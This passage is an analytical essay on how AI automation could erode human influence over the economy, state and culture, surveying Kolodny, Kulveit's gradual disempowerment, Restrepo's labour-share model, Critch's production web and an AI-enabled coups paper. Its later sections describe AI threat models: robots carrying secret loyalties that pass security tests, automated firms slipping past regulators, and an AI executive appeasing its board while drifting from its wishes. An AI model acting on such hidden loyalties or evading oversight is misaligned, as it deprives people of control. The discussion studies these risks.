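A voter may accept the expected-value reply and still feel that a 1 in 60 million chance gives them hardly any say. One view is that influence is meaningful only if it is large enough in absolute terms. Kaczynski assumes something like this when he complains about one-millionth shares. On that view, an increase in the number of voters is a loss in itself, even if everyone keeps an equal vote.

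Growth can reduce a person's chance of deciding the result without reducing the expected good they do for others, so people who want their own preferences to count have more reason to regret growth than people who mainly want to benefit their fellow citizens.

Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that many familiar political ideas, including the case for democracy, rest on a concern that no one should stand above or below anyone else. On his view, citizens have a claim to an equal opportunity for influence, however much or little that is. Increasing an electorate from 100 voters to 100 million cuts each person's chance of casting the deciding vote, but it does not place any voter above another.

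In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny explains what it means to stand below someone. It requires an ongoing relation that ranks one individual human being above another. The superior may have more power over the other person than that person has in return, a greater ability to give commands that people generally obey, or respect and consideration that the other person does not get. A drought can ruin a farmer without being the farmer's superior, and Kolodny thinks a collective such as Indonesia or Procter and Gamble cannot be anyone's superior either. The people who hold power within a collective still can be.

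Kolodny's Car Wash example shows why the amount of choice a person has may not be what matters. A boss has equally good business reasons for dismissing an employee and for keeping him, so either decision would be acceptable. The boss tells the employee that he can keep his job if he washes the boss's car. This gives the employee an option he would not have had if the boss had simply dismissed him, but it still seems wrong. Kolodny's explanation is that the boss is using power over another person for an improper purpose.

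The two views differ about a village of 100 people whose hereditary chief takes any given villager's advice one time in twenty. Each villager has far more influence over decisions than a voter in a country of 100 million. If the absolute size of that influence is what matters, the villager is better off. On Kolodny's view, the villager has a complaint that the voter lacks, because the chief can overrule everyone else year after year and nobody can overrule the chief. An investor with 51% of a company's shares has a similar position within that company, however many small shareholders there are.

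Real democracies do not fully meet the ideal of equal influence. Elected officials have much more power than the people who vote for them, at least until the next election, and critics of arguments like Kolodny's ask why this is not a hierarchy too. Regular elections and limits on the use of office may answer part of the objection. Voters in closely contested American states also have more influence than other American voters. This would look more like luck than rank if those states changed at every election, but it is harder to dismiss if the same states stay close for decades.

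People can also have equal influence when everyone has almost none. If a hundred million people were equally unable to prevent a famine, none would rank below another, but all would have reason to want more control over what happened to them. Kolodny treats such reasons separately, as interests in having a better chance of leading a fulfilling life. Even workers with no boss can have this kind of complaint when competition alone forces them to accept dangerous conditions. Equality among them would not make the work safer, but a government able to enforce safety standards might.

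## The argument that people lose influence when systems stop needing their work

Employers need staff, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have reasons to look after people that do not depend on votes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that large systems serve people as well as they do mainly because of these needs, which AI could remove. They argue that people could then lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

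### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large systems working in their interest. Explicit control means deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from a system's reliance on human labour and thought. If a factory's workers keep leaving for better jobs, its managers have to raise pay or improve conditions, even if none of the workers set out to change company policy. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control does more to keep systems serving people, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

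Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People can spend mainly because they can earn. The argument is that if AI systems did the work instead, wages would disappear, and unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

The argument about the state draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who held that governments became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check by reducing the need for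 those people.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have so far needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could make ideas less dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and people did much of the spreading, so the case is only weak evidence that culture could evolve without them.

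Some critics reply that institutions had stopped serving most people long before AI. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. The economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim these systems fully satisfy people, only that AI threatens whatever keeps the systems partly in line with what people want. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answers that the argument does not require anyone to have been in charge. Systems that fail people badly enough have had to change because they could not run without people's cooperation.

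The objection seems stronger than these replies allow. If American policy followed elites when the economy needed nearly everyone's work, then being needed gave most citizens little say over policy, and they have less say to lose. But Gilens and Page studied who won disputes over policy, not whether governments kept people fed, schooled and fit to work. Even if implicit control gives people little power to steer a system, it may limit how badly the system can treat them, and losing that limit would matter a great deal.

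### A strike in a growing workforce

A hypothetical example helps to separate two kinds of loss. Suppose 100 people and 100 machine workers each make one unit of output a day. The people's combined share of the 200 units is 50%, and each person's share is 0.5%. If the number of machine workers then grows to 9,900, output rises to 10,000 units, the people's combined share falls to 1% and each person's share falls to 0.01%.

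When machines join a system, one person's share falls as far as it would if the same number of people had joined. This dilution happens in any growing group. But when the newcomers are machines, the system can keep running even if all the people go on strike.

| Workforce | One person's share of output | Output lost if all the people strike |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people and 100 machine workers | 0.5% | 50% |
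| 100 people and 9,900 machine workers | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 people and no machine workers | 0.01% | 100% |

A larger workforce dilutes each person's influence, while replacing people with machines also reduces their influence as a group. One person in a workforce of 10,000 has little influence, but all 10,000 can stop production by acting together. If machines replace 9,900 of them, the remaining 100 have little influence even when they all act together.

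Each person in the example still makes one unit a day, and the employer loses 100 units a day during the strike whether it has 100 machine workers or 9,900. The threat of a strike may therefore win the workers a pay rise. But an employer still getting 9,900 units a day can wait out the strike, and has little reason to let the strikers change how it runs the rest of the business.

Cowen also says that a single person has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, but that societies rarely unite in that way. He expects AI systems in different countries to have just as much trouble colluding, and so expects checks and balances to last. Mowshowitz replies that the argument never relied on collusion. The example supports him, since the machine workers in it keep working and don't act against the strikers.

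The 1% figure holds only if the machines run without human help. Suppose ten of the 100 people maintain the machines and nobody else can. If the machines soon break down without maintenance, those ten people can halt almost all production by stopping work, although they make up only a thousandth of the workforce. How much influence workers lose therefore depends on whether any essential task still needs a person.

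### Labour's share when machines can do all the work

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy in which either people or computers can do any kind of work. Replacing one unit of human work takes some amount of computing power, or compute. His paper *We Won’t be Missed* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This makes full automation possible, though it may take a lot of compute. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

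Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. He says it may include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back, and he suggests hospitality, the arts and, with some humour, academic economics as examples. If only people did a certain kind of bottleneck work, compute would build up in the rest of the economy while that work held back output. At some point, moving compute to the bottleneck would become worthwhile. He concludes that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, though people may carry on doing some of it alongside them.

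In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is

Y = A × (Q + H).

Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. In a competitive market, workers earn the value of the compute that their work saves. Labour's share of income is then

H/(Q + H).

As Q grows and H stays the same, labour's share approaches zero. The strike example is a special case in which each machine worker counts as one unit of compute. With Q at 9,900 and H at 100, labour's share is 1%.

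The formula doesn't give a date for the fall in labour's share. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together could manage about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all those computers. The estimate for computers is from 2023, and capacity has grown since. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, labour's share would fall below half only after capacity had grown at least 80,000-fold from that level. Better algorithms might do the same work with much less computation, so these figures are a poor guide to when the fall would come. Restrepo's point is about the long run, for which he cites a possible upper figure of 10^54 operations a second. Human work would then be a negligible part of the total.

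Labor's share of income can shrink without wages falling. Restrepo argues that total wages would stay at or above their level before AGI, because a representative group of workers could always produce things the old way, without AI. If markets are efficient, moving these workers out of the AGI economy cannot raise total output, so they must already contribute, and earn, at least what they would produce on their own.

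Restrepo accepts that this reasoning breaks down if the group also needs scarce resources such as land or energy, which the AGI economy would compete for, but he thinks AGI would help expand their supply. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful. They think AI systems might price people out of necessities even in a rich economy, much as Moravec imagined. They call this absolute disempowerment, and contrast it with relative disempowerment, where people live comfortably but have a shrinking part in economic decisions. Restrepo's workers are relatively disempowered. He ends by saying that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

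Some of the assumptions behind this result may fail. If compute stopped growing, labour's share would settle above zero. If only people could ever do some bottleneck work, labour would keep a substantial share and strikers in those jobs would keep their power. Restrepo considers the objection that a therapist's human touch cannot be copied, and answers that a large enough team of expert AI systems, available at any hour, could make up for its absence. This is plausible for treating an illness, but less so where people value having a human do the work, as they might with a judge. Even then, labour's share would hold up only if demand for judges grew along with the economy. If judging is supplementary work, as Restrepo suggests it may be, and AI could do it at some cost, that cost would cap what a judge can earn.

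Workers' influence may also rise before it falls. People who do essential work that AI cannot yet do earn a premium for being scarce. Restrepo finds that this premium disappears once AI can do the last of the tasks open to them. Wages adjust gradually if the limiting factor is compute, but can drop suddenly when a new algorithm arrives if the limiting factor is algorithms. The last irreplaceable workers might therefore have unusual leverage for a while, even as other people lose theirs.

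All of this follows from a model, not from observed wages. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) commend him for defining AGI in economic terms but call the result a "possible — and radical — future".

### Whether property protects people's influence

In Restrepo's model, the income that doesn't go to labour goes to whoever owns the compute, so people's share of income can be larger than labour's share. If every citizen owned an equal part of the compute, they could all become richer without working. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

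This would deal with poverty, but it might not preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could keep a good deal of wealth through capital ownership or redistribution while AI systems made more and more economic decisions. They also cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the old sources of wealth may therefore not be enough to keep power when new ones grow faster. The example applies less to people who own the new source, which in this case is compute.

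Cowen also raises ownership as an objection, asking why an AI future would not be decentralised, with "plenty of human ownership to boot". Mowshowitz answers that owners who insist on approving each decision will lose out to owners who let their AI systems act alone. People would then own systems they no longer direct. This answer depends on competition leaving owners very little room to keep approving decisions, an assumption that concerns operators as much as workers.

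### Votes and the comparison with oil states

People would also keep their votes. The chance that a vote is decisive doesn't depend on whether the voter has a job, and politicians in many democracies work hard to please pensioners. In a comment on Kulveit's *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), one reader asks why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to production. Another replies that the people who do contribute care about those who don't, for example because they are family. That is probably part of the explanation, but it is less reassuring about an economy in which hardly anyone contributes.

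Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but worry that they would decide less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and citizens might find the results too complex to criticise. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI profits would also lose less by ignoring its citizens or cutting back their rights.

Their main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their own people. They argue that citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If they are right, oil states partly show what could happen when a state no longer needs its people's work.

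Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil producers may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. For *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and argued that oil did hinder moves to democracy, but only from the 1970s on, when many governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

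If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. Profits that stay with AI companies would not free a government from relying on its taxpayers the way a state oil company can, although heavy taxes on those profits might. The kind of state that receives the money also seems to matter. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. There is more evidence that outside income helps autocrats stay in power than that it turns democracies into autocracies.

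Oil states are also an imperfect comparison because they still need people to serve in the army, run ministries and keep order. Even a strong effect of oil would not show what happens when a state can automate those jobs as well. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the argument, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or refuse to work. On his view, oil states have escaped only the less important constraint, so they would be poor evidence for or against the argument about automated states.

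### How losses could reinforce one another

If people keep their votes, they could use them to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues support such taxes, but they warn that relying on the state shifts the burden from one system to another. People who had depended on employers would depend on the government instead, at a time when the government needed them less. Citizens would lose economic leverage over the state, and the state would gain it over them. Letting the state protect culture from harmful AI content would also give officials more power over what people read and hear. Giving voters more power over the state would make it more vulnerable to any influence AI systems had on voters' opinions.

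Pressure can also spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which may bring friendlier laws and higher profits. The tobacco industry, for example, spent money for decades to influence public policy and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues see no reason to expect the links between the economy, the state and culture to favour human interests by default.

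Kulveit has since compared some of his critics' replies to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always under another cup. When he points to a loss in the economy, they expect another system, such as the state, to make up for it. He was speaking for himself, not his co-authors. His complaint is fair against anyone who relies on the state without explaining why it would stay responsive, but it doesn't show that all three systems would fail together. A country might write strong protections into law while its workers were still hard to replace. Another reader of Kulveit's post asked for detailed examples of how a state or a democracy might change over the next few years, instead of small illustrations of abstract points. Without that detail, readers can tell from the argument which way things would change, but not how quickly.

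Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next one worse, and leave out negative feedback, in which people notice what is happening, organise and slow it down. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects disempowerment to vary more between countries than the original argument suggests, because protections such as the European Union's labour laws may soften the loss of jobs.

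His term "social singularity" describes a point at which people react to the expectation of very advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives. If many people expect to be disempowered, their reaction might therefore help prevent it.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict in the original argument, but he overstates how passive the people in it are. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down early. They also propose limits on AI's role, but expect these to be stopgaps unless countries coordinate. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that suppressed unrest can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

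His examples also come from economies that needed people. Film studios could not easily replace their writers in 2023, so a strike could put pressure on them. As machines do more of the work, a strike stops less of production. Resistance that relies on withholding work is therefore most likely to succeed early, when many people may not yet see a reason to resist.

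## Running a system and setting its direction

Workers may not be the only people who lose leverage over large systems. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) argued in *Autonomous Technology* that the people who run these systems often have little say in their direction. In his view, operators still make decisions, but those decisions may not have the effects they expect.

Winner thought that large systems rarely fit the usual view of tools, in which a person decides what they want, picks a means of getting it, uses it and judges the result. His reason was that most people meet these systems at a single point, for example as customers or employees, and hardly anyone follows the whole process through. He used the term reverse adaptation for the opposite order, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. A small example he took from American schools was the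 College Board's entrance tests, which used multiple-choice questions that a computer could mark. Teachers warned the testing organisation that schools would not value writing unless the tests required it.

The same thing happens in large organisations. After the moon landings, NASA had achieved its purpose but still had its staff and equipment, so it proposed new missions that could use them. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis that would justify their own expansion. Anyone who took over such an organisation would inherit its equipment, staff and the customers who relied on it. Winner concluded that whoever is in control, whatever their class or original motives, will take roughly the same steps to maintain and expand the system. He pointed to Lenin, who in 1918 urged the new Soviet state to adopt Frederick Taylor's methods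 of timing and directing factory work, despite seeing capitalist brutality in them.

Winner's claim goes too far. The Soviet Union and the United States both built power grids and steelworks, but the two countries differed greatly in who owned them and how workers were treated. NASA's budget also fell sharply after the moon landings, so an organisation that looks for a new mission doesn't always get the money for it. Winner suggested measuring how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending follows from the needs of existing systems, but didn't do it. Studies of what happens when a country or company suddenly loses its leader can test his claim more directly.

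Winner and the French writer Jacques Ellul, on whom he drew heavily, disagreed about whether governments would set the direction of large technical systems. Ellul expected the state to end up coordinating all of them. Winner thought that such systems would turn to the state for money and favourable laws but would have the power to resist its control.

### Control without knowledge

Winner also describes operators who could not change course when they wanted to. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise under a plan for war on two fronts. Moving one of its 40 army corps took 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, all on a fixed timetable. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke said it could not be done. Winner takes the story from the historian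 Barbara Tuchman, who cites evidence that the army could have changed the plan. If she is right, the Kaiser's real problem was that he depended on Moltke to tell him what was possible.

The Kaiser could start the system but not adjust it, so he lacked part of operational control as well. The American bombing of North Vietnam is a clearer case of an operator who could run a system but not set its direction. The US government could order or cancel raids, but a review by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the south. Intelligence staff counted the bridges, roads and railway tracks destroyed, but they did not work out how this affected the enemy's ability or will to fight. The review recommended a barrier of sensors and weapons, and predicted that it would need repeated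 improvement as the North Vietnamese overcame each version.

With better information, the American commanders might have realized that the campaign was failing. But knowing this would not have been enough if they had still felt unable to stop, as an operator facing competition can.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story in which many automated companies compete and trade with one another. In the story, people lose control of the economy without any one person or machine taking it from them.

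The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Rival software companies turn it into a management assistant, which reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff, and firms that don't use it this way fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, make deals faster and begin to form an economy of their own. With the help of robotic manufacturers, they become a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

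Because banks are now too slow for them, the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to audit. The firms also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web of firms for their basic needs and cannot shut down its well-defended facilities. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humanity dies out.

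Critch then changes who does what, but every version ends in extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep the firms' business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In a much faster version, self-running organisations trade in a new digital currency and make deals with almost every major company within 150 days.

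Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people may lead at different points. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may even find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one firm refuses to automate, another takes its business, so the next step still happens but a different firm takes it. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer.

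Critch chose the endings, so the agreement between his versions illustrates the idea but does not make the outcome more likely. In the discussion that followed, he estimated a chance of at least 10% that this kind of competition between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century. He based that estimate on his own judgement, not on a model.

### Alignment or bargaining

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the story does not explain what happens to the firms' owners. An AI system is aligned with someone to the extent that it tries to do what that person wants. If every firm's AI were aligned with its shareholders, Christiano would still expect the firms to automate, trade and produce as efficiently as they could, but for the shareholders' benefit. He asked how that goal could disappear if all the machines shared it. An aligned AI chief executive would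 tell the board what was happening. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. Competition may explain why firms produce and invest so much, but it doesn't determine who benefits.

Critch answered with a story in which a board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings make the firm slower than its rivals, so the board holds fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they cannot reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining between the boards. Christiano sees it as a failure of alignment, because a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent is an AI that keeps its board happy from day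 to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by looking after people. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm that reinvests all its profits grows by 20% a year, and that its rivals start at the same size.

| What the rival does differently | Rival's growth per year | How much larger the first firm is after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
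| Spends 1% of its profits on people | 19.8% | 1.09 times |
| Spends 20% of its profits on people | 16% | 5.4 times |
| Waits for human approval, which halves its growth | 10% | 78 times |

On these figures, a firm can give people a small share of its profits at little cost, but it loses a lot if it waits for them to approve its decisions. Christiano thought that preserving human values would cost very little. Critch agreed about the long run, but expected firms that ignored those values to outcompete the others early on. Christiano is more likely to be right if people mainly need a share of the profits, and Critch if they also want a say in the decisions.

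Christiano's objection makes it hard to see how everyone could die while every AI faithfully served its owner. It is less reassuring about directional control, because shareholders might receive everything their firms earned without any of them being able to slow the economy down. People who owned no shares would have even less say.

Others in the discussion thought bargaining could succeed. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested that people could ask aligned AI systems to design ways of cooperating. Carl Shulman, who also studies the risks of AI, pointed out that a handful of governments have legal authority over the leading companies and enough power to force a slowdown. A bargain between a few governments is easier to imagine than one between thousands of company boards. Governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction, and Shulman expected aligned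 AI advisers to warn them of the danger. He accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but thought it unlikely. He also said the situation could change if small firms or countries became able to match the great powers' AI.

### One developer out of five

How much one operator can change an industry's direction depends on how the operators' efforts combine. Suppose one of five equally capable AI developers stops work. The figures in this example come from invented assumptions, not real companies.

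Suppose one of five equally fast developers stops. If progress is the sum of their efforts, it slows by 20%, and an advance that was 12 months away now takes 15. If the fastest developer sets the pace, progress barely slows, because the other four are just as fast as before.

| Developers that stop | Progress left if efforts add up | Progress left if the fastest sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
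| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

When the fastest of five developers sets the pace of progress, one developer stopping makes no difference unless the other four have already stopped. But if all five stopped, progress would end. Each developer is like a voter in an election won by a large majority, whose vote counts toward the result but does not decide it.

Suppose next that one developer is three months ahead of the rest. If it stops for good and the others continue at the same speed, they reach each later milestone three months after the leader would have. The delay is shorter if the leader's staff, chips or customers move to a rival and speed it up. It could be longer only if the rivals had relied on the leader, for example by copying its published research.

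The fastest developer sets the pace in this way only if the developers' progress is predictable. Suppose an advance depends on luck, and each developer has the same small chance of making it on any given day, independently of the others. If a developer working alone would need 60 months on average, the first of five makes the advance after an average of 12 months, and the first of four after 15. Losing one developer then delays the advance by as much as it would if their efforts added up. A single developer matters more when nobody knows which approach will work than when all five are using the same known method.

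These calculations assume that other developers' behaviour stays the same. In practice, a developer that stops might persuade its rivals or a government to act, or a rival might overtake it. AI companies' attempts to slow down in 2026 provide some evidence about these effects.

### Responsibility in groups with feedback loops

If no operator can set the direction alone, it may also be hard to say who is responsible for the result. Winner recalls the trial of Lieutenant William Calley for the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley argued that he was an insignificant part of a vast military machine, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field.

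Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that a gap of this kind becomes unavoidable once AI agents are autonomous enough. They model groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In their hospital example, a diagnostic system informs a treatment system, a doctor reviews the treatment advice, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic system.

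To measure an agent's autonomy, they multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in these loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

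- Only those who affected the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given the outcome when they acted.
- At least one person or agent must have more than a negligible share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

Suppose the smallest loop has k members. Some outcomes depend only on those members, so nobody else can have a share in them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because it depends on autonomous agents whose beliefs the other members cannot fully know. The shares can therefore add up to no more than k × (1 − Λ). This is less than 100% whenever

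Λ > 1 − 1/k.

The right-hand side is the accountability horizon, which is about 0.67 for a loop of three members. In an invented example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.62, so the shares can just reach 100%. If Λ rises to 0.70, they can reach only 90%, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. The theorem does not apply to groups without a mixed loop, such as officials who review drafts from an AI system that never receives their reactions.

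The theorem is about responsibility and does not limit operational control. The trading firm can switch off its agents whether or not Λ is above the threshold. The theorem has some bearing on setting direction, since people can hardly steer a system if they cannot foresee what it will do.

The theorem's assumptions limit it further. Tibebu and Shemtaga treat each AI agent's behaviour as a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it would do by itself. They also assume that the pattern of who influences whom stays fixed and that feedback settles into a single stable state. A race in which each firm's automation pushes the others to automate faster may not settle, so the theorem might not apply to the production web. They ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups but acknowledge that this tests the model's internal consistency, not its fit with real systems. They claim that audits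 and transparency cannot close the gap at a given level of autonomy. Transparency could still help in practice, because they count an agent as less autonomous once its supervisor can read its beliefs more easily.

The cap on each person's share causes trouble even without AI agents or a loop. Suppose someone acting alone sets off a firework that has a one in six chance of starting a fire, and it starts one. Under the cap, that person can bear only a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody else can bear the rest, so the four conditions conflict. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such cases below their threshold by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%. They take this assumption from a legal test of causation rather than deriving it from their model.

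The limit of 1 − Λ is doubtful too. An outcome can be almost certain, and so foreseeable to everyone, even if every agent's beliefs are private. The paper also mentions that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a shared harm. The theorem shows a problem with one strict way of dividing blame, but not that nobody can be held accountable for what a group of people and AI agents does.

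### How a few operators could gain control

Operators in these examples do not control their systems' direction because they depend on other people or have to keep up with rivals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could free a few of them from relying on other people. A very small group, or even one person, might then seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

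Coups have so far needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse to give it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could make these helpers unnecessary. Military or political leaders could replace them with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Senior people in an AI project or a government could keep exclusive access to AI systems with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could take over.

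Gradual disempowerment starts from the same premise, that institutions stop needing people, but here the operator gains the influence everyone else loses. The Kaiser gave way in 1914 because Moltke told him the army could not be redirected. A ruler with an automated general staff might get a new timetable within minutes, or at least find out whether one was possible.

A rival with similar AI systems could still stand in the leading group's way, so the size of the group's lead matters. How much a lead of a few months is worth depends on how fast AI capability grows. If capability, however measured, doubles every year, a three-month lead puts the leader about 19% ahead. If AI systems take over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader eight times as capable. The leading developer out of five can delay progress by only three months if it stops. If it carries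 on, though, it may gain an advantage that nobody else can resist, and with it a great deal of power to take over the industry.

Such a coup would require AI systems that reliably obey the plotters. The same technical success would protect Christiano's shareholders, but here far fewer people would benefit. The systems would also have to do the work of the soldiers, police and officials they replaced, and nobody with comparable AI could discover the plan in time to stop it. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the case for the danger rests on how past coups have worked and on what AI may become able to do.

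Even after a successful coup, a leader who no longer answered to anybody at home might have limited control, because other countries could have AI systems almost as good. The leader would then be under the same pressure as Critch's boards to hand over decisions for the sake of speed. Operators have the least control over a system's direction when several rivals are evenly matched, human approval slows the system down a lot, and nobody can enforce an agreement. If the rivals could enforce an agreement, they would control the direction jointly. A single group could control it alone only if it was far ahead, its machines obeyed it, and it no longer needed other people's cooperation.

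Protecting against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Rules and audits need not add to competition. Having several strong suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to seize power, but more companies would have to agree before the industry could slow down.

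## Experiments with mixed groups of people and AI agents

The calculations about blocs assumed that AI agents always act alike and never respond to the people around them. Researchers can test these assumptions on a small scale by putting people and agents in one group and recording who follows whom. Many of these experiments use coordination games, in which players earn money or points for making the same choice as a partner. They build on an earlier experiment with only people.

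### Committed minorities among people

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30, which included some of the researchers' own helpers. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and each partner typed a name for it. Both partners gained 10 cents if their names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The helpers then switched to a different name and used it until the game ended.

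In five groups, the helpers made up at most 21% of the members, and the new name failed. On average, only 6% of the other members were using it in the final round. In the other five groups, the helpers made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the remaining members adopted the new name. In two groups of the same size, the successful minority had one more member than the failed one. That extra person may have been decisive, although the two groups contained different people and chance could explain some of the difference.

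*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes a simulation of much larger groups. Each simulated player remembers the last 12 names it heard and uses the most common one. The tipping point is a committed minority of about 24.2% at every group size from 1,000 to 100,000, so the number of committed players needed rises from 242 in the smallest group to about 24,200 in the largest.

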